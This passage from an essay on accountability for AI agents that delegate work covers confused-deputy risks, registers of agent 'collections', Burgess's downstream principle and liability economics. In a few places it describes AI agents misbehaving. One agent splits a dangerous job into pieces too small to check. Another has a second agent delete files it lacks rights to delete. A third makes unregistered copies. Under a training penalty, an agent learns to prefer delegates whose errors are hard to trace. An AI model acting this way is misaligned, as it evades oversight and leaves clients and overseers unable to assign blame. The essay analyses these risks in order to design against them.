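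The rule doesn't help if the first agent already had too much access. It can also fail for the other company's agent, which has its own permissions. If that agent runs the server's backups, it may be able to delete any folder, and an agent with no delete rights could ask it to do so. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described this kind of mistake in 1988 and called it the "confused deputy". The other agent can guard against it by checking whether the requesting agent has permission to do what it is asking for.

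Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, want the controls to depend on the task. For actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database, they propose stricter *liability firebreaks*, which are points where someone has to accept responsibility before the task continues. They also want delegators to keep splitting a task until each part has a result that someone can check. The instruction "free 50 gigabytes without touching these folders" would meet that requirement much better than "tidy up the disk".

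Tomašev and colleagues worry about delegates that carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter. In a chain of such agents, a slightly wrong instruction can pass through many agents unquestioned. The researchers therefore want delegates to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. They would exempt tiny tasks, because the checks would take more effort than the task justifies. An agent could exploit this exemption by splitting a dangerous job into pieces too small to check.

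Blycha and colleagues deal with that problem by regulating the group. In their proposal, published in November 2026, an agent and every agent it creates form a *collection*, whose members all act under the authority of one responsible person or company. It would work like this:

1. The responsible person decides in advance whether the agent may create others, how many, for what purpose and to what depth.
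2. Each new agent gets its own entry in a public register, under the entry of the agent that created it, and a digital credential that can't exceed its creator's.
3. Some limits apply to the collection as a whole. If each agent may delete 50 gigabytes, an agent with 19 copies could delete a terabyte, but a limit on the collection would stop it.
4. An agent can't approve a request for extra permission from an agent it created.
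5. Withdrawing the first agent's credential also stops every agent below it.

Like the algorithmic corporation, the collection gives outsiders someone to hold responsible without requiring them to count the AIs. But membership depends on whose authority the agents act under, not on whom an AI manager trusts. The collection includes the copy and, in practice, the script, since it runs with the agent's credential. It excludes the freelancer and the other company's agent, which the proposal would handle through contracts that settle in advance who pays for what.

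The responsible person could also be made liable for copies that an agent creates without registering them. This would prevent a company from benefiting by ignoring such copies, provided that someone can trace them. Blycha and colleagues concede that their system can't stop someone from running an openly available model on hardware outside it. The system would only make it harder for such a model to deal with registered businesses. They haven't tested the system yet, but they plan to simulate different combinations of group and individual limits.

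### The downstream principle

A different view is that whoever receives a request should answer for accepting it. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, bases this on promise theory, a way of describing systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its central claim is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than ..." For example, an agent can ask a copy of itself to delete only temporary files, but only the copy can make sure it deletes nothing else.

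From this Burgess derives the *downstream principle*, which holds that the final choice always lies with the receiver. A person who throws a ball doesn't decide whether someone else will catch it. Applied to an AI agent, the principle assigns responsibility one link at a time:

- The language model is responsible for accepting a prompt and for its reply.
- The software that wraps the model and runs its tools is responsible for acting on the reply, however bad the advice was.
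- A tool that makes no decisions is the responsibility of whoever uses it.
- When a result comes back, the agent is now the receiver, so it is responsible for accepting or rejecting that result.

So the agent is responsible for the script, while the freelancer and the other company's agent are responsible for accepting the job. The copy is also responsible for itself. Burgess remarks that a cloned human would be an autonomous agent and not the original's responsibility, and the same reasoning would apply to an autonomous copy of an AI.

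Under this principle, delegates rightly can't excuse themselves by pointing to their instructions. The principle also encourages refusals, which are one of the few things that can stop a bad instruction from being passed down a chain of delegates. But the freelancer's power to refuse doesn't clear the agent of responsibility, just as a hired killer's power to refuse doesn't clear the customer.

The analogy of the thrower and the catcher also leaves out the client whose archive disappeared, who never accepted anything. If a ball breaks a neighbour's window, it doesn't matter that the thrower couldn't have forced anyone to catch it.

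Burgess's conclusions are less severe than the principle suggests. The paper makes the AI agent responsible for cleaning up any mess that affects third parties, and gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" for it. It also allows that negligent policies for making or accepting requests could shift the balance of blame. Read this way, the principle is useful for locating each choice in a chain, but someone still has to decide what each party owed the victim.

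It would work badly as a rule for training agents, because it would again reward them for delegating to copies. We could penalize the copy instead, but it may have finished its task and shut down by the time anyone finds the damage.

### The cost of answering for what one can't control

Burgess's best point is that it seems unfair to make someone pay for a choice they could neither make nor prevent. Whether this is a good objection depends on what the payment is for. Blaming the driver in *Maloney v. Rath* for the mechanic's mistake would be unfair, but making the driver pay isn't obviously unfair, since the injured person had even less to do with the repair.

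Making a delegator pay for a delegate's mistakes can also be useful when the delegator has little control. Suppose a freelancer has a 2% chance of destroying the client's archive, which would cost $50,000 to recreate, so the expected loss is $1,000. A $200 backup would cut that expected loss to $100. A company that doesn't have to pay for the freelancer's mistakes has no financial reason to make the backup, but one that has to pay will make it, because doing so cuts its total expected cost from $1,000 to $300.

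Now suppose that no precaution would help. Making the company pay can't make the freelancer more careful, but it affects whether the company hires him. If the job is worth $600 to the company after his fee, the company won't hire him, which is the right result because the job would do more harm than good on average. If the job is worth $3,000, the company will hire him and cover the occasional loss. The economist Steven Shavell argued more generally in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980) that liability without fault affects how often people do risky things, as well as how carefully they do them.

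This argument assumes that the company can pay and can estimate the risk. Blycha and colleagues warn that liability without fault could discourage companies from using AI agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The company can test a script or a copy many times before relying on it, because the software stays the same. It knows much less about another company's agent, which may change overnight when its developer updates it. That is a reason to let the company recover some of the money from the other company, but it doesn't justify leaving the client unpaid.

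The calculation leaves out the burden on the person being supervised. A company that answers for a freelancer may decide to record his screen all day. If this costs the company $20 and cuts its expected loss by $50, the company gains, even if he would have given up $100 to be left alone. Some freelancers may be able to charge more for such jobs, but one who badly needs the work probably can't. This is clinginess again, with a company in place of the agent. Watching a copy raises fewer objections, unless copies turn out to have interests.

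An AI agent that is penalized in training for its delegates' mistakes can't buy insurance, but it can learn which delegates are risky, and it may also learn whose mistakes are hard to trace. Suppose the penalty for a lost archive is 10. One delegate loses 2% of archives and keeps complete records, so the expected penalty for using it is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. Another loses 5%, but its records are so poor that investigators connect only a fifth of those losses to the agent. Its expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.1, so the agent will prefer the delegate that loses more archives.

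A designer can correct this by making gaps in the record count against the agent. If the agent is penalized 0.5 for every task it gives to an untraceable delegate, whether or not anything goes wrong, the careful delegate becomes the better choice. The EU directive similarly presumes a defect when the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence. The agent may not control what a delegate does, but it can usually choose whether to use one that keeps no records.
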